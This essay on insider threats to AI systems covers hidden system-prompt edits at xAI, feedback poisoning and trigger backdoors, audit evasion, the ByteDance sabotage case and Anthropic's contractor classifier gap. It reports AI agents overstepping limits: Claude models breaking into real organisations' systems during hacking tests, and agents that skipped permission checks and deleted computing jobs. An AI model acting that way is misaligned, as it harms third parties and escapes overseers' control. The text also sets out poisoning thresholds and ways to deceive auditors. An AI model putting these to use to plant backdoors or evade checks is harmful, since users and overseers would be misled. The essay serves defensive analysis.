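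A complete and current archive would still prove little by itself, because the published file is a copy and the model receives its instructions from a different file on the company's servers. Someone can secretly edit the working version and leave the copy alone, so the public keeps reading the approved text. Outsiders also cannot distinguish an honest company that forgets to update the archive from one that is hiding something.

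Asking the chatbot for its prompt doesn't reliably close this gap. In July 2025, a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, an expensive version of the model, refused to reveal its prompt. Even Willison, an expert, could not tell which instructions the product was running on. He first took the refusal as a retreat from openness, then added that it might be a display fault, and later that the prompt another user had extracted might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

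Outsiders need either a way to test the running product against the published text or an auditor who can inspect the company's servers. Such testing is partly possible, with limits discussed below.

### When the owner wants the change

A working review process would probably have stopped the February edit, which xAI disowned as soon as it heard about it. It would not have stopped the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI adopted as policy and published. Reviewers find it much harder to refuse an edit from the person who appoints them than one from a colleague.

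When Grok told a user that the greatest threat to Western civilisation was "misinformation and disinformation", Musk said he would "fix that by morning". KRWG (2025) reported that the new answer was low fertility rates, a concern of his own. Maginative reported that after the Hitler posts he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt. Neither case is an insider attack in the usual sense, and an edit that the owner orders cannot be misaligned with what the owner intended, whatever users think of it.

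It is also not obviously improper. A newspaper's owner may choose its editorial line, and Platformer quotes the writer Max Read as saying that people should treat a chatbot under its owner's control with the same suspicion as a newspaper or cable channel. The comparison holds only if users know the chatbot has an editorial line, and most people who ask a chatbot a factual question don't expect one.

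There is therefore a strong case against relying on review, at least in companies where one person has the final say. The usual reply is that records and outside disclosure can restrain owners as well as staff, and Grok is a fair test of this. Because xAI had published its past prompts, the New York Times could run each version through Grok's API and ask the same 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved the answers to more than half of the questions to the right, especially on government and the economy. In May, Grok declined to say whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. In July, after Musk had complained about an answer on the subject and xAI had added the "politically incorrect" instruction, it named the left. A version for businesses that runs without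 these instructions gave much more neutral answers, which is good evidence that the prompts caused the difference.

The audit was possible only because of the archive, so disclosure did expose decisions made at the top. It is less clear whether disclosure restrained those decisions. xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction after the Hitler posts, but on 15 July, a week after the scandal, it brought back a prompt that allowed such answers. It did respond to embarrassment on a narrower point, telling Grok 4 to rely on independent analysis after users noticed that the model sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI published that change (Willison, 2025).

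Employees can also disclose what an archive leaves out, but xAI does little to encourage them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that xAI had no public whistleblowing policy and rates the quality of its arrangements 1.0 out of 10, compared with 5.7 for Anthropic and 5.4 for OpenAI. Missing information earns no credit, so xAI's internal arrangements may be better than its score suggests.

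On this evidence, disclosure is a weaker restraint on owners than on staff, who can lose their jobs. But if an outside auditor could see the log of who changed the prompt, disclosure could do what review can't and prevent a company from falsely blaming an edit on an unnamed employee. In February and May the public had only xAI's word for who made the edits. An auditor with access to the log might have confirmed the company's account as easily as contradicted it.

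### How far hidden instructions move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports the largest set of experiments on this subject, covering 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their attitude to an issue from 0 to 100, most then talked with a model instructed to change their mind, and they rated the issue again. A basic instruction to persuade moved people by about 8.3 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation. A shift of eight points would take a mild opponent at 45 to a mild supporter at 53. An instruction to persuade with plenty of facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, or 27 per cent more, but it also made the models' claims less accurate.

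These figures are probably an upper estimate of the effect of one conversation after a secret prompt edit. The participants had agreed to discuss a political issue and spent a whole conversation on it, and the researchers measured the effect immediately afterwards. A Grok user who asks about a baseball player's salary gives the bot much less opportunity to influence their political views. But users also come back, sometimes daily, and nobody debriefs them as the researchers did with the participants.

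Warnings seem to give people some protection, as the title of *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicates. Some participants read a general warning before talking with a model that was trying to change their views, and one study added a group that also learned the model's specific motives. A company can give users a general warning that chatbots may be biased, but it can't tell them the motive behind an edit it hasn't discovered.

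There are also limits to how much a prompt can change a model. *Political Plasticity* (2026) reports that simple system prompts assigning a political stance had limited success in shifting models' yes-or-no answers to political questions. The researchers then wrote longer prompts that spelled out what the stance implied for particular topics. Grok likewise kept leaning left on abortion and discrimination in the New York Times test, despite xAI's edits. Musk complained that too much "garbage" was coming in from the underlying model for a prompt to fix.

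Specific commands seem to work better than labels. A model told to "be conservative" has to work out what a conservative would say, and its training works against this. Commands such as "ignore these sources" or "raise this topic", like the February instruction, need much less interpretation. A prompt engineer who has a grudge or has been bribed would also find specific commands the easiest to write.

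### Whether anyone would notice

Users found the February edit because Grok displayed its instructions, and the May edit because the answers were absurd. Someone who wanted to avoid detection would keep the altered answers relevant. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose an e-book with a chatbot's help. For some of them, the chatbot was instructed to nudge them towards sponsored titles. For others, it described those titles neutrally, and the interface was identical. Shoppers expect recommendations, so a pushy one doesn't look out of place, and they never see what the neutral chatbot would have told them.

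Statistical tests can detect changes that people miss. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) adapts one that needs no access to the model's internals. The tester asks the chatbot a fixed set of open-ended questions many times, then does the same at a later date. A second program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the tester calculates how similar the average answer from the first date is to the average from the second. To check whether the difference could be chance, the tester shuffles the two batches of answers together, question by question, splits them at random and recalculates the similarity, then repeats this many times. If fewer than 5 per cent of the random splits look as different as the real one, the test reports a change.

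Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of prompts, some identical and some with a religious or political bias added to one prompt. In the political trials, the biased prompts instructed the model to believe a conspiracy theory but never to mention it, and the questions didn't mention it either. The test classified between 95 and 100 per cent of the pairs correctly, depending on the model and the type of bias. In another trial using Grok 4's real system prompt, it classified all 50 correctly.

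This is encouraging, but the researchers assumed that the underlying model stays the same. Companies update their models often and without notice. The test also can't distinguish a malicious edit from a harmless one. At a 5 per cent threshold, someone who checked 20 topics every day would get about one false alarm a day, unless they corrected for the number of tests.

Harmless differences are common. *AgentProv* (2026) checked 75 services offering models through the marketplace OpenRouter and found that 44 per cent departed from the format the model's developer specifies, in some cases by adding hidden system prompts. It also examined an existing test that compares models' answers character by character, and found that adding a single blank space as a system prompt set off the test on three of five models. *AgentProv* instead proposes a method based on how a model uses tools, and short added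 prompts did not affect its results. This helps when checking which model a service is running, but it would make the method a poor way to catch a one-line edit.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes how a company could deceive its auditors by learning which questions they ask and adjusting the altered product until it answers those questions as it did before. The auditors could not then detect the change even with unlimited questions. Companies pose this danger more than junior staff do, since a prompt engineer acting alone would rarely know what the auditors ask.

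Ordinary users would therefore probably miss a subtle edit. An outsider who was already testing the right topics would have a good chance of noticing the change, but not of learning who had made it or why. The company could detect the edit far more easily, because it holds both the approved text and the text its servers send to the model. A simple program could compare the two every minute and raise an alarm at any difference. That would expose an employee who had bypassed the review, provided the employee couldn't also edit the approved copy or switch off the alarm.

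## Changing a model's behaviour through ratings and training examples

A company can't check ratings against an approved version, as it can with a system prompt, because it hires raters to find out which answers people prefer.

### From a rater's choice to a model's habits

A language model first learns to predict text, much of it from the internet, in a stage called pre-training. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes the usual method of the time. The company first trains the model on sample conversations. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one. The company uses these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the main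 model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters take no part in this last step. The reward model replaces them and reproduces what it learned from their choices, including their mistakes.

Companies now also train models on ratings from other models and on tasks that a program can mark, such as maths problems, so human raters probably have less influence than in 2023. They still matter on questions of taste, tone and caution, which a program cannot mark.

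The reward model's scores rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has a score of *a* and answer B a score of *b*, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Equal scores give A a 50 per cent chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2.2 points gives it a 90 per cent chance. Training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. If raters chose A in 90 per cent of comparisons, A's lead settles at about 2.2.

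In the last step, developers train the model to earn high scores, but subtract a penalty to keep it from drifting too far from where it started. They set the strength of this penalty, β. If training works perfectly, the model's chance of giving a particular answer is proportional to that answer's starting chance multiplied by e^(score/β). When the penalty is weak, small differences in score can therefore produce large differences in how often the model gives each answer.

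In a hypothetical example, a woman asks a model whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. Answer A tells her to check with a pharmacist first, and answer B tells her to go ahead. Honest raters prefer A 90 per cent of the time. If dishonest raters supply 10 per cent of the labels and always record the opposite of what they think, the measured preference for A falls to 82 per cent (0.9 × 0.9 from the honest labels plus 0.1 × 0.1 from the flipped ones). If one group supplies 60 per cent of the labels and flips them all, the figure falls to 42 per cent, and the reward model learns to score B higher.

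| Share of labels flipped | Measured preference for A | A's lead in score | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 | almost always |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | almost always |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% |

The last column assumes perfect training, a β of 0.1 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer. Under those assumptions, flipping 30 per cent of the labels barely changes what the woman reads, while flipping 60 per cent gives her the wrong advice nearly every time. Real training is much messier, but the pattern explains why a few bad labels usually do no visible harm and a majority can do a great deal.

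A group can reverse a result with less than a majority of the labels if its members always vote for B, whatever they honestly prefer. If honest raters favour A by 90 to 10, the group needs just over 44 per cent of the labels. If they split 60 to 40, it needs only about 17 per cent, and the new answer is also less likely to seem strange.

The group's influence on a topic therefore depends on its share of the labels on that topic. Suppose a company collects a million comparisons, of which 500 concern ibuprofen and blood pressure. A group that supplies 300 of those 500 provides 60 per cent of the labels on the topic but only 0.03 per cent of all the data. Such a share is hard to arrange on a common subject with thousands of raters. It could happen without planning in a small language or a medical speciality, where a vendor may have only fifteen qualified people and nine of them may know each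 other.

This example makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. A reward model generalises from similar cases rather than treating each topic separately, so honest labels on other drug questions would pull its scores back towards caution. A dishonest group might need to supply far more than 60 per cent of the labels on a very narrow topic, or a majority on a wider one. The group's share of the whole data set would still be a poor measure of the danger.

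### Experiments with corrupted ratings

*Poisoning* is the deliberate corruption of training data. In most experiments the poisoner plants a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when the prompt contains a secret word or phrase, called the *trigger*.

Rando and Tramèr tested whether a dishonest rater could plant a backdoor that switched off a model's refusals. They took a public set of about 42,500 comparisons in which Anthropic's raters had judged which of two answers was less harmful. In some of these, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They then trained reward models and chat models on the altered data, using versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters.

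The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the smaller version scored the less harmful answer higher in 73 per cent of test pairs. After the researchers altered 0.5 per cent of the data (212 comparisons), that figure fell to about 42 per cent when the trigger was present, so the model usually scored the more harmful answer higher. Its accuracy did not fall when the trigger was absent, so a company running its normal tests would have seen nothing wrong.

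Corrupting the chat model took about ten times as much poisoned data. The backdoor worked reliably only when the researchers altered about 5 per cent of the data, or some 2,100 comparisons. One likely reason is that the chat model has to produce a harmful answer during training before the reward model can reward it. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the training method has to tolerate bad labels because human raters often disagree. When they poisoned only prompts about murder, 3 per cent was enough, though the backdoor then worked poorly on other subjects.

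Five per cent of the data would be a lot for one person to poison. At a company with a thousand equally busy raters, fifty would have to collude, and the paper acknowledges that this rate may be impractical. The researchers also made the attack easier by assuming that each rater wrote the prompt as well as judging the answers, that nobody else rated the same comparison, that nobody looked for dishonest labels, and that the company reused the same prompts in the last step. A rater who only chooses between two answers on a screen can flip labels but can't add a trigger.

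The experiment is three years old, and its models are far weaker than current ones. It gives only mild support to the idea that a narrow target needs less poisoned data, because 3 per cent of the whole data set is still nearly 1,300 comparisons. It did not test what happens when a group outvotes honest raters on a rare topic without using a trigger.

### Experiments with corrupted text and sample answers

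A much-cited study of poisoning, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), concerns pre-training, which raters don't touch. The researchers trained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked on every size of model, even though the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

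The same researchers tested fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further on sample answers. This is closer to the work of contractors, whom they mention as a group that an attacker might infiltrate. They poisoned training examples for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 so that it would refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again, the backdoor's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. They found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

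Rando and Tramèr's conclusion that the share of poisoned ratings matters more than the number seems to contradict this, but their evidence is thin. They found that the attack worked less well after training twice on data with 3 per cent poison than after training once on data with 5 per cent, which tests the effect of repeating the same ratings. Neither study kept the number of dishonest ratings fixed while adding more honest ones, so it remains unknown whether a few hundred ratings could corrupt a large model as a few hundred documents can.

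Clean data may offer so little protection against a backdoor because honest contributors never use the trigger. Prompts that contain it form a tiny topic on which the poisoner supplies every example, and adding clean data doesn't reduce that share. Flipped labels on an ordinary subject, without a trigger, are easier to counter because honest raters keep adding correct labels on the same subject. If this is right, contractors who write prompts and sample answers pose a greater risk to a company than contractors who only choose between answers.

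Neither study covers what happens after the poisoning. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pre-training survives realistic post-training. In a separate test with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model from English to German. Poison in post-training data is followed by less clean training that could weaken its effect, which is one reason to take it more seriously than its small volume suggests.

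Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which larger ones picked up malicious behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data faster than smaller ones did. They also cite tests in which data filters alone failed to keep poisoned examples out of post-training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government's research programme on backdoors in AI models, concludes that inspecting a model's weights for signs of a backdoor works much better on small models than on large ones. Even when defenders find a backdoor, nobody yet knows how to remove it completely without harming the model's normal performance.

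### Why an insider is a likely route

Banerjee and Aarne argue that public web text and post-training data attract different attackers. Anyone can put poisoned text on a public website and hope that a company will collect it. They compare this to "spray and pray", since the attacker can't tell whether the text will get past the filters or be used in training. Post-training data is mostly private, so an attacker usually needs someone inside the company. An insider may also be able to find out how the company filters this data, which probably gets lighter checks than web text.

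They point out one exception. Companies may train their models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in their products, which anyone with an account can give, so an outsider with many accounts can act as a dishonest rater without being hired.

Their argument is persuasive about engineers and data managers, but weaker about raters. A freelancer who sees one comparison at a time can't see the filters and often doesn't know which company the work is for. They treat insiders as employees with access to training infrastructure, and judge an attack by such people moderately likely. They consider foreign governments the most likely attackers and list recruiting insiders among a government's methods. They think ordinary criminals have little reason to bother, since stealing a model or its users' data pays better. A data-labelling vendor should therefore worry less about thieves than about a government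 placing or recruiting people in its workforce, which takes patience but little money.

How easily testers can find poisoning also depends on the kind of damage it does. Banerjee and Aarne regard a general political slant as the least worrying result because testers can find it by asking political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until someone uses the trigger. Reversed advice on a rare topic falls in between. It needs no trigger and appears whenever a user asks about the topic, but testers will miss it unless they happen to ask about that topic too.

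Banerjee and Aarne recommend extra scrutiny of data from outside suppliers and more research into ways for suppliers to prove that their data is sound, such as a record of everyone who handled it. For all data sets, they recommend logging every change and requiring more than one person to approve it. These measures would stop someone from rewriting other people's labels, but they would not catch a rater who submits a dishonest label, because the records would correctly show that nobody had tampered with it.

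### What stands in a dishonest rater's way

The simplest check is to give the same comparison to several raters. Suppose three people judge each pair and the majority decides. With a tenth of the labels flipped at random, A wins about 91 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent when one rater decides. But if a group supplies 60 per cent of the labels on the topic, majority voting lowers A's share from 42 per cent to 38 per cent. Using several raters therefore protects against scattered bad raters but slightly strengthens a group that already has a majority. A vendor can avoid this by drawing the three raters from different teams or countries, if it has enough qualified people.

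It also costs three times as much. In the Anthropic data that Rando and Tramèr used, a single person chose each prompt and ranked the answers. Anthropic had not tried dividing the work because it was already getting good results. Rando and Tramèr note that having one person write the prompt and another judge the answers would make the process more robust. This would help most against backdoors, since the person who adds a trigger could no longer also reward the model for obeying it.

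When several people have judged the same comparisons, a vendor can also measure how often each rater agrees with the others. Someone who flips every label will soon stand out, but someone who flips only a few may not if the vendor looks only at the overall figure. If honest raters prefer the better answer 90 per cent of the time, two of them will agree on 82 per cent of comparisons. A rater who judges 1,000 comparisons and flips the labels on 30, all on one topic, will agree with honest colleagues on about 80 per cent overall, which looks like ordinary variation, but on only about 18 per cent of those 30. A vendor that calculates agreement separately for each topic would see this at once, unless dishonest raters outnumber honest ones on that topic, in which case the honest ones would look like the problem.

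Low agreement with other raters doesn't prove that a rater is dishonest. A nurse who disagrees with fourteen non-medical raters about drug interactions may be the only one who is right. A vendor that drops everyone who disagrees with the majority loses experts as well as saboteurs, and it teaches the remaining raters to guess what others will say.

Raters' lack of information and control is probably a greater obstacle than any of these checks. They rarely know whether the company will use a batch for training, for testing or not at all, and they don't know how many other people are labelling the same topic. They can't choose which comparisons they receive, so someone hoping to change a model's advice on ibuprofen might work for a year without seeing a relevant question. Months may pass before a new model appears, and even then raters can't tell whether their labels had any effect.

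These checks do not constrain a project lead at the vendor, who may write the instructions that tell raters what a good answer looks like. If the lead writes that sending people to a pharmacist is unhelpful, honest raters will give the cautious answer a lower rating. They will also agree with one another, so every check on individual raters will find nothing wrong. Editing the rating instructions is therefore the closest equivalent in this work to editing the system prompt, and a second person should approve any change for the same reason.

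### The ByteDance intern

The best-known accusation of sabotage during model training involves code rather than ratings. ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. It alleged that he had "maliciously interfered" with the training of its models (Fortune, 2024). ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), but also said that rumours of losses in the millions of dollars were "seriously exaggerated" (Mo and Goh, 2024).

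Accounts differ on how long the interference lasted. ByteDance said that Tian tampered with a research project in June and July 2024 because he was unhappy about how the team shared its resources, and that the company's official projects were unaffected, according to TechNode (2024). On a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted interfering by hand about five times over some ten days. He said he did it to stop or stall the programs of another intern who had been shutting down other people's work. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), a report by the technology desk of the Chinese news outlet Phoenix, compares his account with a document from former colleagues. They allege that the sabotage lasted about four months and also affected a strategically important video-generation project. Three people signed the document, and the outlet found evidence that they had worked at ByteDance.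 This makes the document more credible but doesn't prove its allegations.

A Beijing court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and rejected ByteDance's demands for 8 million yuan and a public apology. ByteDance has appealed, and the case was still open in October 2026. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company. In a Bloomberg interview relayed by 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), he accepted that he had behaved wrongly but called it a vigilante act. IT之家's *北京首例“破坏人工智能模型刑事案件”宣判* (2026), from a Chinese technology news site, reports that another saboteur, an algorithm engineer, received five years and ten months in prison in Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model.

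The published allegations about the training runs describe wasted work rather than a model that gave users bad answers, but the case is still relevant to detection. According to the former colleagues, the team spent May to July looking for the cause of intermittent faults that could have come from the hardware, data, settings or code. They say Tian joined the meetings about fixing them. On 30 July, someone investigating another fault happened to notice altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only Tian and the machine's owners had used it.

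If the colleagues are right, skilled engineers took months to recognise sabotage that was crashing their own programs. Flipped ratings don't crash anything, so nobody would have a reason to investigate. But a vendor has to record who supplied each label to pay people. If the vendor keeps those records and shares them with its client, an investigator who suspects tampering on a particular topic could trace the labels more easily than ByteDance's team traced the code.

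### Careless and machine-made labels

Most bad labels probably aren't sabotage. In the Ponemon Institute's survey of insider incidents of all kinds, negligence was about twice as common as malice, and people paid by the task have an obvious reason to hurry. The accuracy of Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model gives a rough idea of how noisy ratings are. It agreed with the recorded choice 73 per cent of the time, which they describe as on a par with the best results for that data set. The remaining cases include carelessness, honest disagreement and the reward model's own error, but the figure doesn't show how much each contributes.

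Careless raters do less harm per label than malicious ones. A rater who clicks at random pulls the measured preference towards 50 per cent but can't push it past that point. If 60 per cent of the labels on ibuprofen were random, the preference for the cautious answer would fall from 90 per cent to 66, and the model would still learn to favour that answer. Flipping the same number of labels would reverse the preference. A company can make up for random errors by buying more labels, but buying more from a dishonest group increases the harm.

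Raters who get their labels from a chatbot introduce errors that aren't random. If nine of fifteen specialists paste their comparisons into the same chatbot, and it tends to pick the more confident answer, their labels will share that bias even if they have never spoken to each other. Because their labels agree, they will also pass the agreement checks that catch careless colleagues. It is hard to tell from the labels how often this happens, because a choice between two answers is a single click, with no text to examine for signs of a machine.

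Sample answers written by another model can also pass on that model's traits, even when the text has nothing to do with those traits. Banerjee and Aarne describe this effect, called subliminal learning, which occurs only if both models derive from the same original model. They therefore recommend recording which model produced each machine-written example. A contractor who passes off a chatbot's answer as their own makes that record false, which is most worrying when the chatbot is the client's own.

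The results of carelessness and sabotage can also look alike. Reese and colleagues found that models often develop backdoor-like weaknesses without an attacker, by learning false shortcuts from their training data. A company that finds its model responding strangely to a phrase therefore can't conclude that someone planted the response. The company can learn more from its records of the raters. If the vendor occasionally shows raters a comparison they have already judged, those who click at random will contradict themselves about half the time. Honest raters and deliberate saboteurs will both mostly repeat their choices, so a vendor that tests only for consistency won't detect the saboteurs.

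## Contractors who reach models without the usual safeguards

Raters and testers have to use a model to judge it, and their access creates a risk separate from dishonest ratings. Some use models that the public can't use yet, or models without the safety classifiers that check other people's conversations. For eleven months in 2025 and 2026, about 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms could use Claude without the classifiers meant to stop it from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic had not chosen to allow this and doesn't seem to have known about it for most of that time.

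### Why contractors get less protected models

Companies collect much of their human feedback before they release a model, so raters often see versions that the public doesn't. *Anthropic*, a set of online notes on the documentation for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, lists three tasks for the company's crowd workers: choosing between answers, evaluating safety, and adversarial testing.

Red-teamers, or adversarial testers, often need a safeguard turned off. If a classifier blocks a tester's question about a dangerous pathogen, the tester learns that the classifier works but not what the model would have answered. The developer needs to know both, since somebody may later find a way past the classifier. Specialist organisations get similar access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, mentions outside organisations that test its models before release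 with reduced safeguards against hacking.

Even an honest tester can do harm with a model that lacks the usual safeguards. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's disclosures, says that the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times in July 2026, using several models with internet access. In ten of the runs, the models took action against real targets. Anthropic has since asked every organisation with this kind of access to commit to best practices.

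Ordinary raters have much less need for a model without safeguards. A rater comparing cover letters loses nothing if a classifier checks the conversation for dangerous biology. A careful company would remove a safeguard only for a specific team and task, then restore it when the task is done.

### One flag with two effects

Anthropic first released models with blocking classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025. The classifiers did not work on its human feedback platforms until April 2026, though nobody had turned them off. In that time, people on those platforms had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in the August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon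 filters off* (2026).

The cause was a flag, a setting that makes software treat some requests differently. It was meant only for internal use, but traffic from the feedback platforms also carried it. The flag stopped the classifiers from blocking anything or logging what they would have blocked, so no dangerous conversation reached a reviewer.

Both effects make sense in an internal test. An engineer who deliberately sends a model hundreds of dangerous questions doesn't want a classifier to block them or to overwhelm the reviewers with false alarms. The setting becomes a problem when it also applies to people outside the company. Anthropic's own teams worked on the same infrastructure as the contractors, so the setting may have been right for only some users.

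The gap probably lasted more because the log was lost than because the blocking was. If only the blocking had failed, reviewers would have seen flagged conversations continue when they should have been stopped, and would probably have asked why. With the log missing too, it looked as if nobody ever asked about weapons on the platforms. That should have seemed odd, because Anthropic was paying red-teamers to ask dangerous questions there.

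*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a software blogger's commentary, recommends controlling blocking and recording separately, so that turning off a block never turns off the record. It also recommends regularly sending fake dangerous requests to check that they raise an alarm. Red-teamers on the feedback platforms were in effect already sending such requests, so the problem could have been found by noticing that no alarm had gone off.

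Anthropic's August report describes a problem caused by another leftover setting. An employee whose AI use was outside the company's monitoring gave an AI agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of these deleted a large number of computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks the deletion was a mistake but cannot confirm it because nothing had recorded what the agent was doing. This case involved an employee rather than a contractor, but again nobody had checked whether an old setting still suited its new use.

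### What vendors' screening could not stop

Anthropic left the vetting of these 50,000 people to the vendors that supplied them. It now says that many vendors lacked screening "capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is the less demanding of Anthropic's two scenarios involving chemical and biological weapons. The February edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes CB-1 actors as individuals or small groups with limited resources who want a weapon of a known type.

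Anthropic also admits in a footnote that, before April 2026, such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance as a red-teamer. Red-teaming would have been good cover because it involves asking about weapons.

According to the February report, Anthropic's safeguards include manually vetting users who are exempt from the classifiers. A customer with a legitimate need for an exemption therefore had to pass a check, while tens of thousands of contractors had the same exemption by accident. The Next Web reports that the vast majority of these contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, rather than only choosing between prepared answers.

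Very few people want to build a biological weapon, which limits the danger even in a group this large. If one person in a million would seriously try, the chance of finding at least one among 50,000 randomly chosen workers is about 5 per cent. But contractors aren't a random sample, and someone who already plans to build a weapon might apply for a red-teaming job because it promises looser rules. Such a person is unlikely to have known about this gap in advance, though, because Anthropic itself had missed it.

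### Searching the old conversations

The classifiers had left no record, but Anthropic still had transcripts. It ran a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent during the eleven months and instructed it to flag harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither.

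Staff read all 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for legitimate research or to make a weapon.

This is good evidence that no contractor outside the red teams openly and persistently asked for help with a weapon. It is weaker evidence about the red-teamers, who had the job that Anthropic says a dangerous person could have got. If ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were real misuse disguised as testing, a random sample of 30 would miss all ten about 43 per cent of the time. Even a reader who opened one of the ten might not recognise it as misuse, because a test and a real attempt can contain the same words.

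The result also depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which can't be determined from the number it flagged. Researchers could estimate how many it missed by hiding known harmful conversations among the real ones and counting how many the model finds. That estimate would be too low if real offenders phrased their questions more carefully than the people who wrote the test conversations.

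A search of past transcripts can also turn out later to have been incomplete. Anthropic reviewed its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which a Claude model had broken into other organisations' systems. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that the company disclosed a fourth six weeks later. The fourth case may have been outside the first search's scope, so it doesn't prove that the search failed, but it is a reason not to treat the first count as final.

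Anthropic argues that the gap did little harm, mainly because most of the conversations were short and it thinks meaningful help with a weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026) disputes part of this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, arguing that a group that has solved most of its problems may be stuck on only one or two, and a single good answer could then make a large difference.

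Another weakness of the argument is that short conversations can add up. The 133 million exchanges average about 2,700 per person, so a typical contractor had plenty of contact with the models even if each chat was brief. Someone with a plan could have spread it over dozens of harmless-looking chats. Anthropic gives a similar reason for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days. According to a summary by ai.rud.is, the steps towards a biological weapon may each look innocent on their own, and only the sequence reveals their purpose. Finding such sequences would require grouping the transcripts by contractor and reading each person's history as a whole.

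It is still unlikely that somebody used the platforms to work on a weapon. Anthropic calls it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, and that is probably right, mainly because few people want such weapons and building one takes much more than advice. But Anthropic's safeguards are not the reason that few people want them.

### The February rating

Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, while the gap was open. It rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible" and listed its classifiers among the reasons. In August it revised the February rating to "low". It also raised its current estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but mainly because of its models' behaviour in hacking tests.

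The labels have no numbers attached, so readers can infer little about the size of the risk from the change of label. Anthropic's explanation is more informative. The company now says the February assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It had left the platforms out rather than misjudged them, so no amount of care with the rest of the assessment would have revealed the gap.

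Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about. thezvi agrees that this matters more than the gap itself. If someone told him they had beaten Anthropic's classifiers, he would think there was a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers didn't run, rather than a prompt that fooled them. Companies put a great deal of effort into finding such prompts, for example by paying outsiders for each one they report, but that work doesn't protect traffic that never reaches a classifier.

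### The contractors' API key

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw in one of the same data-collection platforms and obtained an API key, a code that a program sends to prove it may use a service. They used the key to run models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release because the model is skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

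The access path was open for several weeks. For about two of them, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. It says nobody took model weights, reached customers' data or breached its core networks.

These contractors deliberately exceeded their permissions, unlike the 50,000 who used the tools they had. Even so, they gained only the ability to ask a model questions, perhaps a great many, and could not copy or alter it.

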